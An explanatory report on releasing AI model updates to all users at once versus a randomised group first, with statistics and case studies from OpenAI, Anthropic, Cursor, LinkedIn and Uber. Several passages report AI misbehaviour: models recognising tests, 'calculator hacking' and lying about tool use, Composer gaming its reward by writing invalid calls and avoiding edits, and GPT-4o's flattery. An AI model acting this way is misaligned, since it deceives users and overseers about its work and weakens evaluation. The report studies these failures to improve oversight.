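# Releasing AI model updates to all users at once or to a randomised part of them first

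## What a model update is and two ways to release one

Companies that run AI tools such as chatbots and coding assistants (their operators) change them often. A model update is any change to what such a tool serves its users: a new model, new instructions to an existing model, a different default setting, or different software around the model. Operators can release an update in two main ways. In a full release, the operator gives the update to all users at once or within a day or two and keeps nobody on the old version. In a randomised rollout, the operator first gives the update to users picked by chance, compares them with the others, and then extends the update to more users or withdraws it. Few operators use either method in its pure form. A full release brings improvements to everybody sooner, while a randomised rollout lets the operator separate the update's effects from those of other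 changes in the same weeks.

### What can change in an update

The most familiar kind of update gives the tool new weights. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model replies to a user's text. OpenAI made this kind of update in July 2026, when it brought GPT-5.6 to its chatbot ChatGPT. Operators also revise models without renaming them, and updates can come days apart. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 list a revision of GPT-5.3 Instant on the 3rd, the new GPT-5.4 Thinking on the 5th, another revision of GPT-5.3 Instant on the 16th and GPT-5.4 mini on the 18th.

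An operator can leave the weights unchanged and change the system prompt, a written instruction the model receives before the user's messages. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

Default settings matter too, because most people never change them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator decides how long that reasoning runs unless the user chooses otherwise. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened it for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, having observed that users preferred faster responses. The change also accidentally shortened the reasoning for a third setting, Extended, which OpenAI did not restore until 4 February.

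An AI tool also depends on its serving software, the programs that send each request to a machine, run the model there, keep the record of the conversation and return the reply. Faults in these programs can make the tool worse even when the model hasn't changed. Three such faults affected users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that commentators saw this as a large part of the difficulty.

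### Why tests before release miss effects on users

Before releasing an update, operators run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers), ask staff to use it in their own work, and review the code. An update can pass all these checks and still make a tool worse, as happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, none of which involved new weights.

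One was a single instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company told it to keep text between tool calls (the points where the model runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression (a change for the worse), and Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, on a kind of task that the earlier tests had not included. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

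Another change went wrong only when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, a situation testers rarely create. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once at that point, to save time and cost. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic shipped the change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

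With the remaining change, the tests were roughly right, but Anthropic misjudged its users. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, this had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays on most tasks, which seemed a good trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. OpenAI had moved its own defaults in the same direction two months earlier because it had evidence that ChatGPT users liked faster answers. Programmers may well want something different from people who chat, and benchmark scores don't measure how much quality a particular group of users will give up for speed.

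Much of what people notice in a conversation with a model is also hard to score. When OpenAI revised GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, it described tone, relevance and flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

### How the two designs work

In a full release, the operator finishes its tests, switches all users to the new version, sometimes over several hours, and then monitors it. The operator can compare the numbers of errors, complaints, poor ratings and abandoned sessions with those from before the switch. If the results look bad, it fixes the fault or carries out a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. A rollback is possible only while the operator still has the old version ready to run. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an o4-mini revision intended to improve the length of responses, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had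 detected an increase in content flags.

A randomised rollout compares two groups of users over the same period. The operator first decides how many users to include and which outcome to measure, for example the share of coding tasks that users complete. A program then assigns each user by chance to the new version or the old one and keeps them on it, because it would be hard to judge either version from people who switched between them. The results of the users on the old version show what would have happened without the update. After some days or weeks, the operator checks whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance alone would produce. If the update did badly, the operator withdraws it, and users outside the test never receive it. Otherwise the operator extends an update that did well to more users, often in stages, until everyone has it, though some operators hold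 back a small random group for longer.

### What the update caused

An example shows what the comparison group adds. Suppose users of a coding assistant complete 70% of their tasks in the month before an update and 73% in the month after. An operator that released the update to everyone might credit it with the whole rise of three percentage points. Now suppose the operator had instead left a randomly chosen group on the old version, and this group had also improved, to 72%.

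| Users | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the new version | 70% | 73% | +3 points |
| Left on the old version | 70% | 72% | +2 points |

The causal effect of an update is the difference between what happened with the update and what would have happened without it. We can't observe how the users who got the new version would have done with the old one, so we use the comparison group's 72% as an estimate. The causal effect is therefore about 73 − 72 = 1 percentage point. The other two points came from something that affected both groups, perhaps more practice or easier work that month.

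The same reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Let B be the success rate before the release, N the rate afterwards with the new version, and O the rate that the same users would have had afterwards with the old version. Then

N − B = (N − O) + (O − B).

The left side is what a before-and-after comparison measures. The first term on the right is the causal effect, and the second is background drift. In the example, 3 = 1 + 2. Drift can also hide a regression. Had the comparison group risen to 75%, the update would have cost users two points, while the operator's own chart still showed an improvement of three. (In a real test each of these figures would carry a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of users grows.)

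Operators of AI tools have particular reason to expect drift because they tend to change several things at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 9 July 2026, the day GPT-5.6 became widely available, also list an agent for longer tasks called ChatGPT Work, a new desktop app and a public beta of a website builder. That same day, OpenAI stopped users from creating new group chats and began to retire its web browser, Atlas. A shift in how people used ChatGPT that week could have come from any of these changes.

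Users who choose to stay on the old version also make a poor comparison group. OpenAI, for example, lets paying users select some older models for a time after newer ones arrive. People who go into the settings to find an old model have a reason for doing so, and they probably use it for different work, so any difference between their results and everyone else's reflects the users as well as the models. Random assignment solves this problem because, with enough users, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the version they have, including characteristics that nobody recorded.

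### Three practices that go by the name of gradual rollout

Operators and journalists use "gradual" or "staggered" for very different kinds of rollout. Often they mean only that the operator widens access as its servers allow. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch its next* (2026) describes this as the usual way to launch a model, in which a company announces it, opens it to developers or subscribers, and expands availability as demand grows. An OpenAI employee explained the practice at the launch of GPT-5.5, in *GPT-5.5*, a thread that the user rd started on the forum Hacker News. The company spread the release over many hours to keep the service stable, usually starting with Pro and Enterprise accounts and then moving to the cheaper Plus plan. The employee apologised for making people wait "a random amount of time", but the order was not random,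 because it followed the price of the plan. The first users differ from the last in what they pay and probably in what they do with the model, and the last users have it within a day, so this report counts such a rollout as a full release.

In other cases the operator gives trusted customers access first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026. The US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release because of concerns about cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and that 20 partners would get access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Information reported that Anthropic had similarly shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, with select partners in April.

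OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. GPT-5.6 came with safeguards that could pause or block replies on cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI said it hoped to learn whether they constrained misuse and still let legitimate users do their normal work. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Department of Commerce, ran its own tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, that the administration then approved a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that companies do not need permission and decide the timing themselves.

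OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This design is a good security check because experienced partners can look for weaknesses while few people have access if they find a serious one. But OpenAI could not have learned from it what GPT-5.6 did for ordinary users. The partners were organisations that had passed a government review, and they used the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, while most people use ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that the preview also offered versions with relaxed safeguards. If any of Altman's "many changes" affected the models or their safeguards, the partners had tried something different from what the public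 received. Twenty organisations would also be a small sample, even if OpenAI had chosen them at random.

The wide release was also gradual, but because of server capacity. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reported that it would continue over the next 24 hours. In ChatGPT, only paid plans got Sol, the strongest version. The many users without it could not serve as a comparison group, because people who pay for a chatbot differ from people who do not. OpenAI has continued to release models to chosen customers first. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before others, and started GPT-6.1 Sol with subscribers to its Pro plans.

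The third practice is to choose the first users at random, and it is the only one of the three designed to give a clean comparison. Public announcements often don't make clear whether an operator does this. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised "soak periods" (time in limited use before a change goes further) and "gradual rollouts" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, but it didn't specify how it would select the first users. OpenAI attributes its changes in thinking time to "ongoing experiments", which sounds closer to random assignment, but it doesn't describe their design there. The pace of a rollout doesn't show whether it will give a useful comparison, because random assignment can produce one within days, while a release to hand-picked customers produces no comparison group however long it lasts.

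The right design for an operator depends on how much users lose while they wait for a better version, and how much harm a worse version does before anyone notices. It also depends on whether monitoring can find a regression without a comparison group, and whether a randomised test can measure the harms that matter with the available users before the next update. People may object to an experiment they did not agree to join.

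## The case for giving everyone the new model at once

If a new model is better, releasing it to everyone at once lets all users benefit on the same day. A randomised rollout keeps some users on the worse version until the test ends, and the more users who wait, the more benefit is lost. The same is true of bug fixes. If Anthropic had tested its fix for the Claude Code memory bug on a random half of its users, the other half would have had to work with the bug until the test ended.

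Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software in stages, explains that frequent releases each contain fewer changes, so an operator can reverse any one of them more easily and get fixes to users sooner.

A single version is simpler to run and support, because support staff know what every user has and engineers looking for a fault have only one system to examine. Google advises teams to run only one partial release at a time, since overlapping ones can distort each other's results and make it harder to keep track of the system's state. OpenAI made four ChatGPT model changes in about two weeks of March 2026. Under Google's advice, testing each one for a week would have taken 28 days. However, an operator that wants to be able to switch back immediately after a full release may keep a complete second copy of the system on standby, which Google says takes twice the resources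 of a more traditional release.

### What tests before release leave out

Operators would have less need to learn from live users if they could find out beforehand how people would fare with a new version. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why this is difficult for Composer, the coding model they develop for the programming editor Cursor. They train it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well, but "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Some researchers train models to imitate users, but Jackson and colleagues expect such imitations to introduce errors.

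OpenAI has measured how well its standard tests predict a new model's behaviour in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off just before a reply, and had the new model write that reply. They counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules or misled the user, and compared the results with those from OpenAI's standard test prompts, which it had chosen because they had caused bad replies before. Across three model changes, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The standard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as well as a coin toss, and the replayed conversations predicted it in 12.

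Models can also tell many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the operator will underestimate the problems after release.

Replaying real conversations is therefore a large improvement, but it still has limits. Williams and colleagues tracked faults such as "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live system, which engineers can reduce. A limit that is harder to fix is that the method replaces a single reply, so no user responds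 to the new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor goes further than most operators in learning from live users. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that can put a new version of Composer into use every five hours:

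1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
2. Other programs turn these responses into rewards, numbers that are higher for behaviour that users seem to like.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
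5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The new version has to reach users because of how this kind of training works. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the point with an earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

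0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours suggestions that users will accept more than a quarter of the time. The method works out how to change the weights from the responses to the model's own suggestions. Once the weights have changed, the old responses describe a model that is no longer the one in training, and Cursor must collect new ones. For Tab, deploying a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

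The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Tools that learn from use in this way have a further reason for a full release. Responses from people on the old version are less useful for training the new one, and Jackson and colleagues say their reward signal is noisy enough to need large batches of data. Collecting a batch would take twice as long if half the users stayed on the old version, but only about 5% longer if 5% did. The need for fresh data is therefore a reason to avoid an even split, but hardly an argument against a small comparison group.

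Cursor itself used a comparison to show that the loop worked. It ran an A/B test (a side-by-side comparison of two versions) on Composer 1.5 within Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

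Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are. It also doesn't list an A/B test among the steps of its five-hour cycle, and it may not run one for every version. But even a company that updates its model this quickly did not rely on a before-and-after comparison for its main evidence. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* also reports that the company runs controlled experiments on live users to find cases where automated scores and programmers' satisfaction disagree.

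Training on live responses also created faults. Composer often needs to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had written an invalid call, so the model learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A subtler problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

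Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from these episodes. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users need their work done and will react badly, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. The editing problem only partly fits this view. Cursor found it because the number of edits was easy to count and fell sharply. A model that avoids difficult edits could also raise the share of its edits that users keep, which was one of the three measures in the A/B test. Under either release design, an operator that looked only at that measure could mistake the fault for an improvement.

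### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model can therefore pass a small trial and then produce dangerous output after release, simply because many more people are using it.

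A short calculation shows how much a clean test can rule out. Suppose a tool fails with probability p at each use, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. An operator that has seen no failures in n uses can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3/n.

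Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that drug companies use the same formula when a suspected side effect has not appeared in their trials. In their example, 6,000 patients take a drug for six months (3,000 patient-years) without a case of liver failure. The true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 patient-years. Likewise, a model that handles 1,000 test queries without a failure could still fail on as many as three per 1,000, which would mean three million failures a day if it received a billion queries.

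The formula also gives the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The table applies it to a tool that gets 400 million requests a day, as Tab does.

| True failure rate | Uses needed | Time with all traffic | Time with 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 1 minute | 1.8 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |

This is an advantage of a full release only if somebody recognises the failure when it happens. Williams and colleagues used another model to examine about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from a two-week period. By the formula, a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in a sample of that size would have a rate below 0.43 per 100,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, which raised the limit to about 2.9 per 100,000.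 For a popular chatbot, the number of conversations the operator can examine may therefore matter more than the number of people who have the update. Users partly make up for this limit by reporting problems they run into, and a full release gives the operator many more users who can do so.

That speed also means more failures before engineers can respond. If a model fails once in 10 million uses, the first failure comes after about 10 million uses on average under either design. If engineers then need a day to respond, a full release at Tab's scale will produce about 40 more failures in that day, while a release to 1% of traffic will probably produce none.

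### Seeing a failure and knowing its cause

Finding one example shows that a failure can happen. Showing that an update has made it more common takes far more data. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a widely used rule of thumb for the size of each group in a test:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

δ is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect, and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much the outcome varies between observations. Under this rule, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its statistical power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

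Suppose an update doubles a harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 uses. For an outcome this rare, the variance is almost equal to the rate, so we can take the average of the two rates, 1.5 per 100,000, as σ². The difference δ is 1 per 100,000. Then

n ≈ 16 × 0.000015 / 0.00001² = 2.4 million

observations in each group. The expected counts are 24 cases with the old version and 48 with the new one. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by eight or nine, so a gap of 24 usually stands out.

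A service with 10,000 requests a day in each group would need 240 days to reach the 2.4 million per group that this test requires, and by then the operator would probably have replaced the model. At Tab's scale, a group with 1% of the traffic would reach that number in about 14 hours. A real test would need more requests, because those from the same person tend to resemble each other. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 harms per 10 million requests would take 240 million requests per group, or 60 days with 1% of Tab's traffic. Rare harms are therefore a strong objection to randomised tests at small services, but at large ones only when the harm is extremely rare or the test group is very small.

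A full release collects data faster, but the operator has to compare the period before the update with the period after it. With several million uses in each period, the operator could be sure that the rate had risen from 1 to 2 per 100,000 and still not know whether the update or background drift caused the increase.

This problem appears in OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in several releases of the GPT-5 series. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's release period than it changed between that model and the next. The reverse was true only for the largest shifts. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during these periods, so some of the variation within a release may reflect smaller updates. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, cases of the model lying about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, which would make most engineers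 suspect the new model. Harassment rose from 56 to 63, which ordinary variation could easily explain.

Complaints are even harder to interpret. Hammad and colleagues describe a safety signal, a hint that a drug may cause harm, as an uncertain finding that needs investigation. They warn that media attention and lawsuits can increase the number of reports. A heavily advertised model launch could also increase complaints, because more people will be looking for faults that week.

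An operator without a comparison group can still investigate a failure by replaying the conversation many times with the old and new versions and counting how often each fails. Williams and colleagues' method likewise keeps the conversation fixed and changes only the model. For a fault visible in a single reply, such as a false claim to have searched the web, a higher failure rate in the new version can be good evidence that the update caused it. Replaying won't show whether programmers got more work done or patients followed better advice, because those outcomes depend on what people did after reading the reply.

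### Wrong answers that look right

A common alternative to a full release is the canary release, in which an operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares it with the rest before going further. If the recipients are chosen at random, this is the first step of a randomised rollout. Canary releases are good at limiting the damage from a faulty version. In Google's example, the faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate rises to only 1%. Chamley, of Google Cloud, reports an estimate by the navigation service Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

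In a personal blog post, *Why Gradual Rollouts Don't Work for AI Features*, Pan argues that this success does not carry over to language models. Ordinary software either crashes or doesn't, so engineers can send 1% of traffic to a new version, watch errors and delays for half an hour, and decide whether to continue. A model that gives plausible but wrong advice still replies on time and without an error message, so the usual charts look normal while users get worse help. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering, had this kind of fault. Pan adds that a small sample may miss the unusual requests and long conversations in which a new version does badly, and calls gradual rollouts of AI features "closer to theater". Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, also starts from the premise that AI systems can get worse silently,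 and lists output quality among the things to monitor, along with errors and delays.

These are good objections to the measures engineers usually watch, but not to dividing the users. An operator that watched the same charts after a full release would miss the same wrong answers, and would give them to a hundred times as many people as a 1% release. Most of the measures Pan recommends would work in a randomised test, including the share of tasks completed, how often users have to rephrase a request, and another model's scores for the answers. Pan also objects that a model's replies to the same question vary, which leaves no stable baseline. But that variation affects both groups and averages out as they grow.

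Pan does not recommend a full release either. He proposes running the new version in the background without showing users its replies, releasing it to the company's own staff first, and letting the tool act without human approval only after it has done well under supervision. These steps limit harm, but staff are not typical users and nobody can react to a hidden reply, so an operator would still need another way to learn how the update affects the public.

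Google suggests releasing in stages to deal with weaker measures. The operator starts with a very small group and looks for crashes and failed requests, then moves to larger groups, where it can use measures that are harder to interpret. This also addresses part of Pan's worry about unusual requests, since a larger group will send more of them. Time is the harder problem. Pan expects quality measures to take hours, or days when they depend on what the user does later. If Cursor deployed a new Composer every five hours and needed two days to judge one, it would release nine more before it had the result.

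## The case for giving it to a random part of the users first

A randomised rollout takes longer, but it lets the operator find out what the update itself did and exposes only a small share of users to a bad update. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system for such rollouts at the ride-hailing company Uber. They call it improper to release a new feature to all users at once, because harm may go unnoticed for a long time and a fault can hurt many people even if engineers reverse it promptly.

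### What chance assignment removes

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a test that a property service ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026. A language model reordered the homes that the service's conversational assistant suggested to a random half of its users, while the other half got the old order. Users with the new order scheduled 4.8% more visits through the assistant.

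Visits might have risen that spring anyway, but such background drift reached both halves of the users alike. We can write the average outcome in each group as

new version: U₁ + S + E

old version: U₂ + S

where U is how active the people in that group usually are, S is the influence of the season, the news and other launches, and E is the effect of the update. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

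E + (U₁ − U₂).

S drops out without the operator needing to know what it contained or how large it was, but only if it affects both versions equally. If exam season brings a chatbot many homework questions and the new version is worse at those, the test will correctly show that the new version did worse that month, but the result may not hold in the summer.

The remaining term, U₁ − U₂, is the difference between the people in the two groups. Random assignment makes it zero on average, though not in every test. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are programmers. In two random groups of 100 people, the shares of programmers will typically differ by about 6.5 percentage points, and in two groups of 10,000 by about 0.65 points. The test's margin of error allows for such differences.

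Even a random split can produce groups that happen to differ from the start. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a change to the format in which the Edge browser stores some data. Users should not have noticed it, yet an important measure of engagement fell by an amount that chance alone would produce in only about one test in a hundred. To check whether such a result comes from the split, Microsoft compares the same two groups before the experiment. It also tries a couple of hundred random splits beforehand and uses the one in which the groups were most alike.

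A comparison between two groups can't show harm that both suffer. In an experiment on Microsoft's news site, a configuration error removed the search box from both versions. Satisfaction fell sharply but equally in the two groups, so Microsoft found the fault only by comparing them with users outside the experiment.

Random assignment also makes the two groups of users alike only at the start. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) gives a made-up example of two models that draft emails for 100 users each. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, and users who get an excellent draft bring a more difficult request next. The better model then receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model succeeds on 72.2% of these second requests and the weaker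 one on 83.3%, although the better model does at least as well on both kinds of request. The better model does lower the overall success rate, but an operator would be wrong to withdraw it for that reason. Li therefore recommends reporting which tasks users brought and how each version did on each kind.

### How many people meet a bad update

In an example schedule from Zhao and colleagues, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day and to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. Suppose a tool has a million daily users and engineers discover a fault at the end of the second day. The staged release will have caused 60,000 user-days of bad service, compared with two million for a full release.

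A fixed schedule ignores what the operator learns along the way, so Zhao and colleagues also tried two rules that adjust the size of each ramp. One includes enough users to detect the smallest harm that the engineers care about. The other limits the likely damage. If N users will have the new version and δ is its average effect on the number of orders per user, this rule allows a ramp only when

Pr(Nδ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R.

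In words, the probability that the ramp will lose C orders or more, given the results so far, must be at most R. Zhao and colleagues set R at 10%. They tested the rules on a week of data from an Uber feature that had done no harm, and simulated a regression by changing the test group's results by 5% on average. Each figure in the table comes from 200 trials.

| Rule for the ramps | Regressions detected | Average time to detection | Trials over the loss limit | Average time to release a harmless feature |
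|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 97% | 58 hours | 12% | 67 hours |
| Fixed: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 99% | 52 hours | 22% | 63 hours |
| Enough users to detect the harm | 99% | 54 hours | 14% | 60 hours |
| Limit on likely damage | 99% | 44 hours | 12% | 52 hours |

The rule that limited damage was the quickest at both finding regressions and releasing harmless features, and it exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slowest schedule. All four methods raised false alarms in 1.5% of trials or fewer. Zhao and colleagues still advise teams to start with a fixed schedule, because it is easier to run and understand, and they note that other settings could change the ranking. A regression of 5% is also fairly large, and smaller ones would take longer to find.

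The protection is not always worth the delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that retrains prediction models as their data change. Each retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary before it could replace the old one. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of a rollback, gave better results on 11 of 13 data streams. Presumably the old models went on making mistakes while their replacements were being tested, and few replacements were bad enough to justify the delay.

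*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off that favours caution when updating a simulated robot that handles objects. The robot completed 72.9% of its tasks when its skills were replaced directly, and 67.4% when each new skill first had to pass a series of checks and background trials. But by the sixth and last round, the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% with direct replacement, while it stayed at zero with the checks. The study didn't use random groups, so it supports releasing in stages but doesn't show whether the groups should be random. Together, the two studies suggest that starting small helps most when a bad version does serious harm before engineers can reverse it.

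### LinkedIn's four phases

The fullest account of how to run a randomised rollout comes from LinkedIn. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), named for speed, quality and risk, found that LinkedIn's staff were wasting a lot of time. The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. In 2015 its staff used more than 300 different sequences of ramps, the stages in which a change goes to a set share of users. Experiments averaged four ramps of about six days each, so a typical launch took almost a month. Staff spent 6 days on a 5% ramp and 6.5 days on a 50% ramp, although the two have different purposes.

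Xu and colleagues instead divide a rollout into four phases:

1. Small ramps limit the risk. The operator starts with perhaps 1% of users and widens access as soon as the risk looks tolerable, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. The ramp with the most statistical power measures the effect. If all users are available and there is one new version, this is the 50% ramp.
3. Optional ramps, for example at 75%, check that the servers can carry the load. They should take a day or less.
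4. An optional holdout keeps a small group, for example 5% of users, on the old version, usually for more than a month, to see whether the effect lasts.

The stage of the rollout used for measurement should last at least a week. A one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users, who are the most likely to use the product on any given day. People's first reactions to a visible change also often fade.

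For the small ramps, Xu and colleagues define the risk of the next step roughly as

|δ| × r × q,

where δ is the relative difference between the groups so far, r is the share of users whom the change can affect at all, and q is the size of the next ramp. Suppose an update affects only the 20% of a chatbot's users who write code, and lowers the number of tasks they complete by 2%. Extending it to a quarter of all users would then lower the total by about 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1%. Xu and colleagues set a minimum for both r and q, so that a very harmful change counts as risky however few people it reaches. The staff responsible for each measure decide how large a loss they can tolerate for a day.

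Every day, a program tests whether the risk of each possible ramp is above or below this limit, and recommends the largest ramp that passes. If the results are still inconclusive after seven days, it recommends going ahead. LinkedIn set the program to accept up to a 20% chance of passing a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is safe, because the company had other systems to identify bad experiments quickly. The operator of a tool that gives medical advice would probably rather stop a safe change than pass a risky one.

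Xu and colleagues replayed the method on 484 past experiments. After one day at 5%, it recommended a larger ramp for 58% of them, and a full week of data would have led to the same recommendation. Over the whole series of small ramps, it flagged 29% of the experiments as too risky. It took the others to the 50% ramp in a median of 12 days, about half the time LinkedIn had needed. However, all 484 experiments had run at 50% for at least a week, so staff had already weeded out the changes that did obvious harm early. The replay can't show how well the method would have caught those.

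### Why an even split measures best

LinkedIn measures at 50% because the uncertainty of a comparison depends on how the operator divides the users. Let N be the number of users, q the share with the new version and σ² the variance of the outcome between users. The average of a group of n users has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances:

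σ²/(qN) + σ²/((1 − q)N) = (σ²/N) × 1/(q(1 − q)).

The variance of the comparison is smallest when half the users get the update. If q is the share who get it, the variance falls as q(1 − q) rises, and q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)² is largest at q = 1/2. At any other split, most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and when the split is very uneven, adding users to the larger group hardly helps.

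| Share with the new version | 1/(q(1 − q)) | Margin of error, relative to 50% | Users needed for the precision of a 50% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 5.0 times | 25 times as many |
| 5% | 21.1 | 2.3 times | 5.3 times as many |
| 10% | 11.1 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times as many |
| 25% | 5.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times as many |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | the same |

The formula is symmetrical, so keeping 5% of users on the old version gives the same precision as moving 5% to the new one. It also applies to tests that leave most users out, so if only 20% of users are available, putting 10% on each version gives the most precise result. The formula covers only precision, not how many users an operator should put at risk.

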